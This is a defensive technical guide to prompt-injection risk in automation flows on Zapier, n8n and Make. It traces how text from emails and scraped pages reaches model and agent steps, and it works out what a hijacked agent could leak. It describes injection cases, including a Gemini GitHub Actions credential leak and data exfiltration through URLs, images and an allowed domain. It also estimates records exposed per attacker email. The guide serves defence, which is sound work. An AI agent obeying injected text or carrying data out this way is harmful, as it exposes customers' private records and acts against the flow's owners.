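# Securing AI steps that read incoming email or scraped web pages in Zapier, n8n and Make

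## How automation flows work and where a model fits in

Automation platforms such as Zapier, n8n and Make are online services that let people link the software they already use, usually without writing code. A builder picks an event in one application, such as a new email in an inbox, and chooses what should happen in other applications each time that event occurs. The result is a flow, a sequence of steps that runs without anyone watching. Zapier calls a flow a Zap, n8n calls it a workflow and Make calls it a scenario.

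A traditional flow moves data without interpreting it. It can copy the body of an email into a spreadsheet, but it cannot tell a complaint from an invoice. A builder can now add a language model step that sorts an email, summarises a web page or writes a reply, and the flow passes the model's answer to the next application like any other data. Much of the text that such a step reads comes from strangers, some of whom may want the flow to do things its builder never intended.

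### Trigger, steps, fields and connections

Every flow begins with a trigger, the event that starts it. One or more actions follow, each doing something in an application. In Zapier's example of a sales flow, someone fills in an advertising form on Facebook, and the flow creates a contact in the customer database HubSpot, opens a deal for that contact and notifies the sales team in Slack, a chat application. Some triggers fire as soon as the application sends new data to the platform. For others, the platform checks for new data every 1 to 15 minutes, depending on the customer's plan, according to Zapier's *Learn key concepts in Zap workflows*. A flow can also start at a set time. Builders can add filters, which let a run continue only if a condition holds, and branches, which send it down different routes.

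Each step has fields to fill in. The builder can type a fixed value into a field, or map the field to data from an earlier step so that its content changes with every run. Mapping is how information moves through a flow, and n8n's *Reference data* describes it as pointing to existing values without changing them. So when a builder maps the body of an email into a later step, that step receives everything the sender typed. While building, people mostly see sample data, and Zapier cautions that samples may differ from the data in live runs. Testing a flow on a few ordinary customer emails therefore shows very little of what an open inbox can receive.

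To act in another service, a flow needs a stored connection, which is a password, key or access token that the platform keeps and uses on the user's behalf. n8n calls this a credential. n8n's *Node types* explains that the platform encrypts credentials in its database and lets only certain types of node, its word for a step, use them. These measures protect the key but don't limit what the flow does with the access, and the other service generally treats the flow's actions as the account holder's. Zapier tells administrators who publish a Zap that runs on a colleague's Gmail or Slack account that the Zap acts as that colleague there, so an email it sends comes from the colleague's address.

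### Model steps and agent steps

In *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026) analysed 6,003 public n8n templates that use a language model. The templates contained about 105,000 working steps, or roughly 17 each. The model's main job was writing text in 31% of the templates, extracting information in 18%, and planning or carrying out multi-step work in 17%. (A second model assigned these labels, and a manual check matched them in 192 of 200 cases.) The templates commonly send model output to outside services. Because templates are examples that people share, these figures describe what builders publish more than what companies run.

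A model can sit in a flow in two quite different ways. A model step sends text to a language model and passes the answer to the next step, with the order of steps fixed in advance. Take an invented company that wants to keep an eye on its market. Every morning its flow scrapes 50 web pages belonging to other companies, which means that it downloads their text automatically. A model step summarises them, and the flow writes the result to a shared sheet and a chat channel. This is example B:

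```
every morning → fetch 50 web pages → MODEL STEP: summarise
              → write to shared sheet → post to chat channel
```

Here the builder has fixed everything except the wording of the summaries, so the model cannot pick another channel or skip the sheet. That protection depends on how the builder maps the model's output. Zapier lets a builder define named output fields for the model's answer and map each one into later steps. If one of those fields filled the recipient line of an email, the model would choose the recipient, even though the order of steps had not changed.

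In an agent step, the model itself decides which tools to call, and with what inputs. A tool is an action that the builder has attached to the step, such as searching a mailbox or sending a message. The same invented company has a support inbox that receives 400 emails a day. Each new email starts a flow in which an agent step looks the sender up in a customer database of 12,000 records, writes a reply and sends it. About 80 emails a day get a reply, and the rest need none. This is example A:

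```
new email → AGENT STEP ⇄ tool: search customer database (12,000 records)
                       ⇄ tool: send email
            (the model chooses which tool, how often and with what inputs)
```

n8n's *What agents do* describes an agent as running several times within one execution of the flow, perhaps once to set up, once to call a tool, and once more to evaluate the result and respond. The model therefore reads whatever a tool returns before choosing its next step. An agent can go through many of these rounds. Zapier caps an agent step at 75 tasks (its billing unit) per run by default, and a builder can raise the cap to 500.

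Agent steps also differ in how much the builder leaves open. For each field of a tool, Zapier lets the builder fix the value, have the model pick from a list, have the model write the value, or hide the field from the model. Make has a "Let the AI agent decide" setting for individual tool fields, and n8n's `$fromAI()` function does the same job. Two agent steps with identical tools can therefore be very different to secure. Suppose the builder of example A let the model fill in the search term and the recipient, subject and body of the reply. The flow works well in testing because the model normally searches for the sender and writes back to the sender, but nothing in the configuration requires it to.

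The platforms use their own names for all this, and a reviewer has to translate.

| | Flow | Model step | Agent step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zapier | Zap | AI by Zapier with no tools (a "prompt-only step") | AI by Zapier with tools |
| n8n | workflow | Basic LLM Chain, Summarization Chain, Question and Answer Chain | AI Agent |
| Make | scenario | a module that calls a model | Run an agent |

n8n draws the clearest line. Its chains have neither tools nor memory of earlier runs, as n8n's *Agents vs chains* sets out, whereas its agent node will not work until the builder connects at least one tool, a rule stated in n8n's *AI Agent*. On Make, where steps are called modules, the agent module belongs to an app that Make describes as an open beta, so its details may shift. Its tools need not be small, either. According to Make, a builder can hand the agent a single module, a whole other scenario,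 or the tools of an outside service that connects through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for describing tools to models. One tool on the canvas may stand for a dozen actions in a scenario that someone else built.

Zapier is where a reviewer is most likely to be caught out, because the same step, under the same name, can be either kind. Zapier used to sell agents as a separate product and is now moving them into ordinary Zaps, with no date yet for switching the old product off. Each converted agent becomes a trigger plus a single AI by Zapier step, and that one step contains the prompt and every tool. On the canvas it looks like a two-step flow that asks a model a question. Only the step's "Tools and Knowledge" settings reveal whether it can also send email, change records or, with a "Browse the web" switch turned on, visit websites on its own. (Another Zapier help page still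 lists reading websites as something that AI by Zapier cannot do. The switch is the better guide.)

### Prompt injection

In an automation flow, the builder writes a prompt that tells a language model what to do. The platform adds outside text, meaning anything that someone outside the organisation wrote or could change, and sends both to the model together. Prompt injection is outside text that makes the model follow the outside author's instructions instead of the builder's. It is possible because the model has no reliable way to tell which instructions to follow. An instruction in an email is only stored as text when a flow copies the email into a spreadsheet cell, but it can affect the model's answer or next tool call once the flow maps the email into a prompt.

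The platforms offer some separation. Most models accept a system prompt, which holds standing instructions, and a user prompt, which holds the current task. In Make's agent module, the "Instructions" field supplies the system prompt and the "Input" field supplies the user prompt. Make advises builders to use "Input" both to state the task and to map in data from earlier modules, including emails, so the builder's task and a stranger's message can end up in the same field. n8n's *Basic LLM Chain* shows that the user message in its model step can also combine typed text with content from earlier steps. In Zapier, the builder types a slash in the middle of the prompt and picks an email field to insert there. Even when a builder keeps instructions and outside content apart, no code enforces the separation, though models have learned to follow it and usually do.

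Telling the model that an email is untrusted and that it should ignore any instructions in it probably helps, but builders should not rely on it. *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on an official component that runs Google's Gemini model inside GitHub Actions, an automation platform for software projects. The component's prompt put outside text in a separate section under a warning that the text was untrusted, and the agent could run only a restricted list of commands. The researchers still got the agent to disclose stored credentials using outside text alone. Google acknowledged the flaw and fixed it. This is one case, from software development rather than a support inbox, so it doesn't show how often such warnings fail, but it does show that they can fail even when a large vendor wrote them and added other restrictions.

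Support work has a further difficulty that no prompt wording removes, because customers write in to get something done. "Please send the invoice to my new address" is an instruction from outside the organisation, but it is also an ordinary request that the agent in example A exists to handle. A model that ignored every instruction in the email would be useless there, so it has to act on some and refuse others. The right choice often depends on facts that the email does not contain, such as whether the sender is really the customer.

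### Who the attacker is

The attacker considered here has no account on the automation platform but can send an email or edit a web page. Fendley and colleagues assume a similar attacker for n8n, who is not a user of the workspace and cannot run, edit or approve a workflow, but can do what any member of the public can, such as submitting a form, sending an email or updating a record in a service that the workflow reads. Employees who abuse their access and thieves who steal a builder's password require different defences.

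Being outside the platform hinders this attacker little. In example A, anyone who knows the support address can get text to the model by emailing it, because the trigger starts a run for each message. The attacker cannot read the prompt or the run history, but any reply shows how the flow responded, so the attacker can adjust the next email and try again. A dozen extra messages would hardly stand out among 400 a day.

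An outsider has less control over the flow in Example B and gets no reply from it. The flow runs on a schedule, so an attacker has to put text on one of the 50 pages and wait for the next morning. The people who could do this are the staff of the 50 companies, anyone else who maintains their websites, anyone who has broken into one of those sites and, on pages that display comments or reviews, any visitor. The company running the flow has no control over any of them.

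Some flows run only when a member of staff starts them, for instance by pressing a button after reading a message. Fendley and colleagues count these as open to attack too, because an outsider still wrote what the model reads.

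## Tracing how text from emails and web pages reaches the model

Anyone reviewing a flow needs to know every place where a stranger's text can get into a prompt. The body of an email is the obvious one, but most flows have several more. Finding them is slow, though not difficult:

1. List every step that brings data in. This means the trigger, but also web requests, database lookups, mailbox searches and, for an agent step, every tool that returns something.
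2. Open the run history and read the full output of those steps in a live run. Mark each field that someone outside the organisation could have written or changed.
3. Follow the mappings. When a later step takes a marked field as input, mark that step's output too, even if the step only shortens or reformats the text.
4. At each prompt, note which part receives the field: the system prompt, the user prompt or, in an agent step, the result of a tool.
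5. If a marked field ends up in a sheet, database, calendar or chat channel, find the other flows that read from there and repeat the procedure for them.

A test email speeds this up. The reviewer puts a different made-up word in the subject, the display name, the body and an attachment, sends the message, and searches the run history for each word. Fendley and colleagues automated much the same method in their tool JAW. A word that turns up in a prompt shows that text from its field reaches the model, but a missing word doesn't rule this out, because another branch of the flow or a different choice by the agent might have let it in.

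There is some evidence that paths found this way are real. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that reads a workflow's configuration and follows outside fields, such as the title of a bug report, into prompts and onward through the model's answers. The program flagged 519 paths in 13,392 workflows, and the researchers confirmed that 496 of those paths were exploitable. These figures don't show how many paths the program missed. Emails and scraped pages also go through more conversions than a bug report's title does, so tracing them takes more care.

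### What an email brings in

The trigger's settings decide which fields are available. By default, the trigger described in n8n's *Gmail Trigger* returns a simplified message with its IDs, labels and headers (From, To, CC, BCC and Subject). In *Filter out data from responses to minimize AI utilization*, forum user Chris-NL reported getting only a snippet of each email with that setting on and a "massive payload" with it off. Builders who want the model to read whole emails will therefore tend to switch it off. The builder's choice of what to put in the prompt matters more. Mapping three fields leaves only those three to trace, while inserting the trigger's entire output lets in everything, including headers that nobody has looked at.

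**Subject and display name.** Both are free text. The display name is easy to overlook because it arrives in the same field as the address. For example, Okta's *New Email* documents a Gmail trigger on a comparable automation platform that delivers senders in the form "Name <email@email.com>". Senders set that name in their own mail settings and can put anything there. They can also put anything in the names on the To and CC lines.

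**Plain and HTML body.** An email can contain both a plain-text and an HTML version of its body, and Zapier gives each its own field. Mail programs usually produce matching versions, but the sender's software writes both and nothing forces them to agree. On Zapier's forum, jess123 (2025) reported an email whose plain field held only the signature and disclaimer, probably because of a formatting accident. A colleague who opens a suspicious message in Gmail, which normally displays the HTML version, may therefore not see the text the model read.

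Zapier's "New Email" trigger fires on every reply in a conversation, and a reply usually includes the earlier messages below it. The sender can edit those messages before sending, so even lines that seem to come from the company's own staff count as outside text. Outside text can also arrive from an internal address, such as when a colleague forwards a customer's complaint.

**Attachments.** An attachment's text reaches the prompt only after a step extracts it, although the file's name can get in earlier. n8n's *Email Trigger (IMAP)* has a switch for downloading attachments, which the builder can leave off if the flow doesn't need them. A PDF can contain embedded text that differs from what the page displays, so the extraction method can change the words the model receives. By default, the web-scraping service Firecrawl reads a PDF's embedded text first and uses optical character recognition,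 which reads the picture of the page, only if needed.

An agent step that can search the mailbox can read many more emails than the trigger passes to it. The search module in Make's *Gmail modules* can return up to 500 emails at a time, and any of them may come from a stranger, whatever rule the builder set on the trigger.

### What a web page brings in

A web page's HTML source code contains text that visitors don't normally see, such as developers' comments, image descriptions for screen readers, and paragraphs that the page's styling hides or collapses. Fendley and colleagues list HTML comments, collapsed sections and invisible characters among the places where a person is unlikely to notice text that an agent still reads. Whether any of this text reaches the model depends on how the HTML is converted beforehand.

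Most conversions remove the HTML tags. When an agent uses the request tool in n8n's *HTTP Request*, the builder can have n8n take only the page's `body` element, strip tags and attributes, and leave out any elements the builder names. Zapier's Formatter has a "Remove HTML Tags" function, which Packt's *Removing HTML tags to leave plain text* suggests for emails whose body exists only as HTML. Removing tags leaves the words between them, so a paragraph that the styling hid from visitors reaches the model as ordinary text, with no sign that it was hidden. Image descriptions are attributes, so n8n's stripping drops them, but Firecrawl keeps them.

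Firecrawl also tries to return only the main content of a page, without headers, menus and footers. Firecrawl's *Scrape* describes this as a fixed HTML filter that uses no model, and lists things it can miss, including advertisements, newsletter sign-ups and comment sections. Comment sections are the main concern, since any visitor may be able to write in them. An optional clean-up pass uses a language model to remove these leftovers, but that model also reads the strangers' text, so its output still counts as untrusted. If the page is too long for the model, Firecrawl skips the pass with a warning and returns the original text.

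Firecrawl returns metadata along with the page text, including the title, a description, keywords and the fields that social networks use to preview a link. The site's owner writes all of these, and few visitors see most of them. They reach the model if the builder maps the scraper's whole output to the AI step.

The page a person checks may also differ from the page the flow read. Firecrawl serves stored copies up to two days old by default, so a reviewer who opens the live page to explain an odd summary may not find the text that caused it. A page can also change after a colleague looks at it and before the agent fetches it, which Fendley and colleagues list as a risk for flows that staff start by hand. n8n's request step follows redirects by default, so the text can come from a site whose address nobody entered.

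A model step works from a fixed list of pages, but an agent step with a browsing tool picks its next page after reading the last one, so the text it has just read can influence the choice. A link in an email has the same effect if the agent can open it. For such a flow, the accurate entry under "who can write this" is anyone with a website.

### Shortened and summarised text

Truncation limits how much outside text reaches the model. If the builder turns it on for n8n's request tool, the default limit is 1,000 characters. On a long article, that may well cut off the comments at the bottom. It does little to protect against a malicious email, because the sender decides what comes first.

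An attacker can still influence a summary, even though the model writes it in new sentences. If someone has planted an instruction on one of the pages in example B, the model might obey it and write whatever the attacker wanted. It might also faithfully report, in ordinary company prose, that the page recommends a certain action. Either way, the next reader gets words that a stranger caused, without the signs of where they came from. If that reader is another model, the builder has probably given it no reason to be suspicious.

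Wang and colleagues found this pattern in an issue-labelling workflow for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. One step put the title and text of each public bug report into a prompt asking for suitable labels, and a later step applied the model's labels. The later step never read the bug report, but the report's author could still influence what it did.

The one exception is a model step that can only give fixed answers, such as "complaint", "invoice" or "other". A stranger can affect which word comes back but cannot add their own, so a reviewer can give that output a weaker mark. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* recommends such fixed formats between steps, but it groups lists of permitted values with required field names, which are less strict. A required field called "summary" that accepts any text will pass on whatever the model writes. OpenAI adds that fixed formats and isolation reduce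 the risk but do not remove it.

### Delayed entry through stored records

Outside text can also be stored and reach a model days later. Suppose a colleague of the person who built example B creates a second flow. Every Friday it reads the shared sheet, and an agent step writes a market briefing and emails it to the sales team. A reviewer who looked only at this flow would find no outside source, because it runs on a schedule and takes its data from the company's own sheet. But the sheet holds summaries of 50 websites that the company doesn't control, so text that someone put on one of them on Monday can reach an agent with an email tool on Friday.

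Many ordinary business records also contain text from outsiders, such as the name and address a customer typed into a form, old complaints that a support flow saved as notes, or an email a salesperson pasted in. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) lists calendar invites alongside emails and documents as carriers of hidden instructions. An invite's title and description stay in the calendar, where any flow that reads it later will pick them up.

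A reviewer therefore has to ask who fills each column in every store that a flow reads. A "status" column that staff set from a menu is safe to leave unmarked, but the "notes" column beside it usually isn't. The answer can change without anyone editing the flow that reads the store, because a new form or another flow can start writing there. Deleting the original email doesn't remove text that has already been copied into a record.

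### Sender rules on the trigger

The platforms let builders restrict which emails start a flow. Make's *Email modules* offer filters by sender, recipient, subject and phrase. Subject and phrase filters match text that the sender writes, so they don't keep anyone out, but a sender filter can. *A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025) describes an attack on a copy of a customer-service agent that any incoming email could start, and advises builders to define the exact addresses that may trigger an agent.

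Exactness matters here. The Sender field on n8n's Gmail trigger accepts an email address or part of a sender's name, and anyone can choose a name. Even a full address is only text in the From line, which the sending software supplies. The rule depends on checks that the receiving mail service makes:

- SPF checks whether the sending server may send mail for a domain. It looks at an address used for delivery, which the reader normally doesn't see.
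- DKIM checks a signature that a domain has attached to the message.
- DMARC connects these checks to the From line. It passes if SPF or DKIM passes for a domain that matches the one in that line, and it lets the domain's owner publish what receivers should do with failures.

The mail service records the results of the SPF, DKIM and DMARC checks in the message's headers. In AWS's *Sample incoming email event*, the message passes SPF and DKIM but the DMARC entry is "none", which means the owner of the From domain has published no policy telling receivers to reject forgeries. Before relying on a sender rule, a builder should therefore check whether the permitted domain has a policy of rejecting or quarantining messages that fail DMARC, and whether the company's own mail service follows it. n8n's option to include the Spam and Trash folders should stay off, since a forged message may well land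 in Spam.

All this establishes, at best, which domain a message came from. For a public provider such as Gmail, that proves very little about the person, and a rule that admits the whole domain admits anyone with a free account. Messages from genuine senders can also be unsafe, because a trusted supplier may have lost control of its mailbox, or a trusted colleague may be forwarding a stranger's message. A sender rule is worth having because it narrows the group of people who can start the flow, but the fields it lets through stay marked. Example A cannot use a sender rule and remain a public support inbox.

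### Labels around outside text

Once the reviewer knows where outside text enters, the builder can label it there. The usual method is to put markers before and after the text and tell the model to treat everything between them as material to work on, not as instructions to follow. Google does something similar in its Gemini assistant, surrounding content with reminders to carry out the user's task and ignore adversarial instructions. This is one of five defences Google added on top of the model's own training.

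A label marks where the builder's instructions end and a customer's email begins. Without one, the two can run together, and the model has to infer the boundary. Position also matters. OpenAI warns builders never to put untrusted fields in developer messages, its term for the builder's standing instructions, because the model gives these precedence over user messages. A builder who wants friendly replies can easily make this mistake by mapping the customer's display name into the system prompt, which puts a stranger's text in the most influential place in the flow.

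But no code makes the model obey a label, just as none makes it obey the warning in Google's GitHub component. Fendley and colleagues call such measures useful but say they give no enforceable guarantee. A guardrail step instead scans text separately and returns a result the flow can act on.

Labels also leave gaps, which are easier to fix. In an agent step, the builder may wrap the incoming email in labels but forget that tool results arrive later, outside the wrapping. A customer record or fetched web page then reaches the model unlabeled, unless the standing instructions also cover tool results.

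### The two examples, field by field

Suppose the builder of example A mapped the sender, subject and plain-text body into the user prompt, added a step that extracts text from PDF attachments, and put the sender's display name in the system prompt to personalize replies.

| Field | Who can write it | Where it enters the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Anyone who can send an email | User prompt |
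| Sender's display name | Anyone who can send an email | System prompt and user prompt |
| Sender's address | The sender, within the limits that email authentication sets | User prompt |
| Plain body | Anyone who can send an email | User prompt |
| Quoted thread | The sender, including lines that seem to come from staff | User prompt, inside the plain body |
| HTML body | Anyone who can send an email | Nowhere at present |
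| Attachment's file name | Anyone who can send an email | Nowhere at present |
| Text from a PDF attachment | The sender, or whoever wrote the file | User prompt |
| Customer record | Staff, and customers through forms and earlier emails | Tool result, after the database search |

Builders are most likely to miss the last row, because a customer database feels internal. The model also writes the search term, so a run about one customer can bring in notes that came from another customer. The display name is the quickest to fix, because the builder can remove it from the system prompt.

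In example B, suppose the flow fetches each page with a scraper such as Firecrawl on its default settings and maps only the page text into the model step.

| Field | Who can write it | Where it enters the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| List of 50 addresses | The company's own staff | Nowhere, though it decides which pages the flow fetches |
| Main text of each page | The site's staff, and anyone who has broken into the site | User prompt |
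| Comments and reviews | Any visitor | User prompt, where the scraper's filter misses them |
| Hidden text and image descriptions | The site's staff and contractors | User prompt, where the conversion keeps them |
| Title, description and keywords | The site's staff and contractors | Nowhere at present |
| Linked pages | Anyone with a website | Nowhere, because a model step cannot fetch them |
| Summaries in the shared sheet | The model, influenced by every outside author whose text it read | Prompts of any later flow that reads the sheet |

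In example B, if the builder joins all 50 pages into a single prompt, text on one page can change what the model writes about the other 49. If the flow calls the model once per page, a bad page can distort only its own summary.

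## Working out what an injected instruction can do with the flow's access

The tables above show where a stranger's text reaches a model. The reviewer then assumes that the model obeys an instruction in that text and works out the worst that could follow. This worst case depends on settings the reviewer can see: which tools the builder attached, which of their fields the builder left for the model to fill in, and where the flow sends the result. It is therefore more stable than how often a model would obey, which changes with every new model.

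Fendley and colleagues make this a separate stage in their tool JAW, which lists an agent's tools and then tests each one to determine what it actually permits. They count an attack as successful if the agent leaks a credential, reads or changes data that outsiders cannot reach, or sends a request to a connected service for the attacker. These outcomes make a decent checklist for a reviewer, but they don't include the model writing something false that people believe, which matters a great deal in flows like example B.

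### What a hijacked model step can change

An attacker who hijacks a model step controls only its answer. The damage depends on which fields the builder mapped that answer to. If the answer fills the body of a message to a fixed colleague, the attacker can mislead that colleague. If it fills the recipient line, the attacker decides who gets the message. If it fills part of a web address that a later step requests, whoever runs that website can read the answer.

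Branches need the same attention, even where the model can only choose from fixed answers. Suppose the flow forwards every email that the model labels "invoice" to the accounts department as ready for payment. A stranger who gets the model to return that label has put a bill in the payment queue. A convincing fake invoice might do the same without an injected instruction. Each branch's action should therefore be acceptable for any email.

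A model step can also reveal private data, even though it cannot look anything up. In a variant of example A, an ordinary step finds the customer whose address matches the sender's, and the flow maps that record into the prompt of a model step that writes the reply. The model sees only that one record out of 12,000, so it can reveal no others. A flow that puts a whole day's 400 emails into one prompt for a summary exposes more, because text in any one email can influence what the model does with the other 399.

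### What a hijacked agent step can choose

In an agent step, the attacker can influence which tools the model calls, how many times, in what order, and what values it enters in any field the builder left for it to fill in. Each tool's settings show which fields those are.

In n8n, the builder lets the model fill in a field with the `$fromAI()` function, either by writing it or by pressing a star button at the end of the field that inserts it. According to n8n's *Use AI for parameters*, pressing the button overwrites the field's existing contents, so one click can replace a fixed recipient with the model's choice. Cancelling the automatic setting leaves the function in the field as an editable expression, and the model keeps supplying the value until the builder types something else.

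The function takes a name for the value and, optionally, a description, a type and a default. n8n calls these arguments hints. Given the name `email`, the model looks for an email address in its context, its other tools and the input data, which in example A is a stranger's message. A description such as "the address of the customer who wrote in" helps the model find the right address but doesn't restrict which one it supplies.

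The field's type restricts the attacker a little more. A number or a true/false value can carry much less of a customer's notes than a string, which is the default and accepts any text. The builder can also put fixed text around the model's part, such as "Generated by AI:" at the start of every subject line. This helps the recipient, but the attacker may still influence the rest of the line.

To find these openings, a reviewer can export the workflow as a file and search it for `$fromAI`. The search will miss some because n8n's Code tool does not support that function and takes the model's input another way, and tools from an outside Model Context Protocol service usually come with their own inputs for the model to fill in.

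### Account-wide connections and narrow tools

The connection behind a tool often covers an entire account, but the model usually can't do everything the connection allows. A Gmail credential, for example, may allow its holder to read, send and delete every message in the mailbox. In n8n's Gmail step, documented in *Message Operations*, the builder picks a credential and then a single operation, such as replying to a message or getting a list of messages. An agent whose only Gmail tool is "Reply" cannot search the mailbox or delete anything, although the credential would permit both.

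The fields inside the operation matter just as much. "Reply" needs the ID of the message to answer. If the builder maps that ID from the trigger, the agent can answer only the email that started the run, but if the model fills it in, the agent can answer any message whose ID it has seen. Another setting controls whether the reply goes only to the sender or to everyone on the original email, including any address the sender copied in. For "Get Many", the builder can set a limit or return all messages, and restrict the search to one label, one sender or a range of dates. "Delete" is the most worrying operation because it removes a message permanently. n8n recommends moving the thread to the trash instead if someone may need to recover it.

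The model can do only what the tool's settings and the connection's permissions both allow. However, only the platform enforces the tool's settings. Gmail accepts any request that the credential permits, so a colleague who edits the flow, or anyone who obtains the stored key, can reach the whole mailbox if the credential covers it. Narrow tool settings limit what a hijacked model can do, and narrow connection permissions also limit what these people can do.

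Generic tools undo most of this. n8n's *Understand tools* lists tools that let an agent run code, fetch a website or call another workflow, and the attachable tools in n8n's *Tools AI Agent node* include three databases that people query in SQL: Postgres, MySQL and Microsoft SQL. Each one has its own weak point:

- A web-request tool with a fixed address can reach one service. If the model writes the address, the tool can reach any site on the internet, and on a self-hosted server it may reach internal systems as well. If the builder has also attached a credential, the model can use every function of the service that the credential covers, and it might send the credential to the wrong server unless the platform ties it to particular domains.
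- A database tool with a fixed query and one blank for the customer's address returns matching records. If the model writes the whole query, the only limit left is what the database account may do. An account with write access could change or delete the table.
- A code tool runs code that the builder wrote, so the risk depends on how that code treats the model's input. Code that looks up an order number is narrow, but code that executes whatever text arrives has no useful limit.
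- A tool that calls another workflow also brings in that workflow's own connections, so a reviewer has to open it and start again.
- A shell tool runs commands on the computer that hosts the agent. In the Gemini flaw, commands for reading and searching text were enough, because credentials lay within reach.

An agent with ten narrow tools can be safer than an agent with one generic tool, so the number of icons under an agent step is a poor guide to what the agent can do.

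### The three conditions for a leak

Software developer Simon Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) gives the best-known test for whether an agent can leak data. It names three conditions that are dangerous in combination: the agent can reach private data, it reads outside text that an attacker could control, and it has a way out, meaning it can communicate externally in a way that could carry the data off. Fendley and colleagues trace the Gemini flaw to nearly the same combination.

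Example A meets all three conditions because the agent reads a stranger's email, can search 12,000 customer records and can send a message. A single tool may be enough to meet them. A mailbox tool that both reads and sends gives the model strangers' messages, private correspondence and a way to send data out, and Willison points to a GitHub connector that also combined all three.

Whether each condition is necessary becomes clearer if the builder of example A takes them away one at a time.

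If only staff can start the flow, by typing a question into an internal form, an outsider has no direct route to the model. But a lookup can still bring in outside text stored in the customer records. If the builder could remove all of that text, no outsider could steer the agent, although the agent might still leak something by mistake. Exposure to outside text is the condition that people most often wrongly believe they have removed.

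If the builder instead disconnects the customer database, the agent still answers strangers but has little to give them beyond its own prompt and whatever the sender wrote. It can't leak customer records, but if the model still chooses the recipient, an attacker can use the company's address to send convincing messages to other people. An attacker also wouldn't need private data to delete records or place orders.

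If the agent keeps its database access but saves its reply as a draft for a colleague to send, the attacker receives nothing when the run ends. The draft may still contain private data, which leaves the company if a busy colleague sends it. Blocking outgoing data also doesn't ensure that the answer is accurate. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* discusses Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that restricts outgoing web requests that could carry data to an attacker. OpenAI warns that with this setting on, injected text can still affect how ChatGPT behaves and whether its answer is right.

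An attacker therefore needs all three conditions to steal data, but can do damage without all three. Even when all three are present, the model has to obey the injected instruction, and newer models are much harder to fool than those of 2025, when Willison wrote that an attacker could "easily" trick such an agent. In results that Anthropic published in August 2026 and Willison quotes, the testing company Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts against three Claude models in the coding tool Claude Code, and none succeeded. However, Claude Code was running in a mode that checks the agent's actions before carrying them out, and a flow on Zapier, n8n or Make doesn't gain that check by calling the same model.

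The amount of data an injected instruction can steal also depends on how much the agent's output can carry. Suppose the agent can answer only by choosing one of eight prepared replies. Each reply carries three bits of information, the same as three yes-or-no answers. A customer record of 200 characters, at eight bits a character, is 1,600 bits, so copying it would take more than 500 emails. Stealing a whole database this way would be very slow, but an attacker could still find out whether a particular person is a customer, which may be the information a clinic or debt adviser needs to protect.

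### Write paths and who can read them

A flow has many ways to write data besides the message-sending tools that a reviewer looking for leaks will check first. For each one, it is useful to ask who could read what the model writes there.

| Write path | Who could read the data |
|---|---|
| Reply to the incoming email | The sender, and everyone the sender copied in if the flow replies to all |
| New message to a recipient the model chooses | Anyone the attacker names, including in the CC and BCC fields |
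| New message to a fixed recipient | That recipient |
| Web request to an address the model writes | Whoever runs the website |
| Shared sheet | Everyone with access to the sheet, which may mean anyone with the link |
| Customer record | Staff, later flows that read the record, and the customer if a portal displays it |
| Calendar event | Everyone the event invites |
| Link in a message or page | Whoever runs the linked site, once a person clicks or an application fetches a preview |
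| Image in a message or page | Whoever runs the server that hosts the image, once a program displays it |

The ordinary reply is the path builders most often overlook. Fixing the recipient as the original sender stops the agent from writing to third parties, but in an attack the original sender is the attacker. A reply is therefore safe only if the sender may see everything the model can put in it.

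Any agent that can browse freely can also send data out, even if the builder gave it no tool for sending anything. To fetch a page, the agent has to send the page's address to the server, and the address can contain data. The site's owner can then read that data in the server's log, whether or not the page exists. Willison reports that researchers got data out this way through a web-search tool in Notion and a page-fetching tool in Claude, though Anthropic has since closed the gap in Claude.

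A message can leak data even when it goes only to a fixed internal recipient. If it contains an image from an outside server, the recipient's mail program requests that image when it displays the message, and the image's address can carry data like any other web address. Willison describes this in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, whose agent could email the user's own inbox without approval. The leak happened when the user opened the message. In n8n's Gmail step, the builder can send each email as plain text instead of HTML, which removes the images. Links can still carry data, because many mail programs make any web address clickable.

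Chat applications often fetch a linked page automatically to show a preview, so a link posted in a channel may be loaded without anyone clicking it. A spreadsheet raises a similar problem if it treats text from the flow as though a person had typed it. Text that begins with an equals sign can then become a formula, and some formulas load data from outside addresses.

Knowing which domain a flow sends data to doesn't always tell you who can read the data. Claude Cowork allowed outgoing traffic only to a list of domains, which included Anthropic's own. The security firm PromptArmor showed that files could still reach an attacker through that domain, because an attacker can have an Anthropic account too. Attackers can also have accounts on file-sharing services, form builders and most large platforms that a business would trust.

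### How much one email could expose in example A

With the tools and write paths listed, a reviewer can estimate the size of a leak. Suppose that the database tool in example A returns up to 50 records per lookup, that the model writes the search term, and that the agent can make 10 lookups in a run and then send a reply. If the model obeys an injected instruction completely, one email exposes

50 records × 10 lookups = 500 records,

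which is about 4% of the 12,000. (If the limit of 10 calls includes the reply, the agent has nine lookups left and the figure is 450.) At 200 characters a record, 500 records make 100,000 characters, a very long email but one that a current model can write. An attacker who wanted the rest would need 24 emails in total, provided that each run returned different records.

The result is sensitive to two settings that few builders think of as security settings.

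| Records per lookup | Lookups per run | Records exposed by one email | Emails needed for all 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1,200 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 24 |
| 50 | 74 | 3,700 | 4 |
| No limit | 1 | 12,000 | 1 |

The row with 74 lookups assumes that the agent runs on Zapier with the default cap of 75 tasks per run, that each tool call uses exactly one task, and that nothing else uses any. Real runs would probably manage fewer lookups. In the last row, the limit is the size of the reply. A single email is unlikely to hold 12,000 records, so the agent would have to spread them over several messages or use another write path.

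These numbers are upper limits. If the model obeys only a fraction *p* of the attacker's emails, the attacker needs about 24/*p* of them on average. If one in 10 succeeds, that is 240 emails, which might pass unnoticed over a few weeks. If one in 100 succeeds, it is 2,400, or six days of the inbox's normal traffic, and somebody should notice. A more resistant model therefore makes stealing the whole database slower and easier to notice. It helps much less against an attacker who wants one particular person's record, since that takes a single success.

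The agent in example A needs only one lookup, to read the record of the customer who wrote in. It can reach the other 499 records because nobody set a lower limit. Reducing that excess access is part of the redesign.

### What one web page could do in example B

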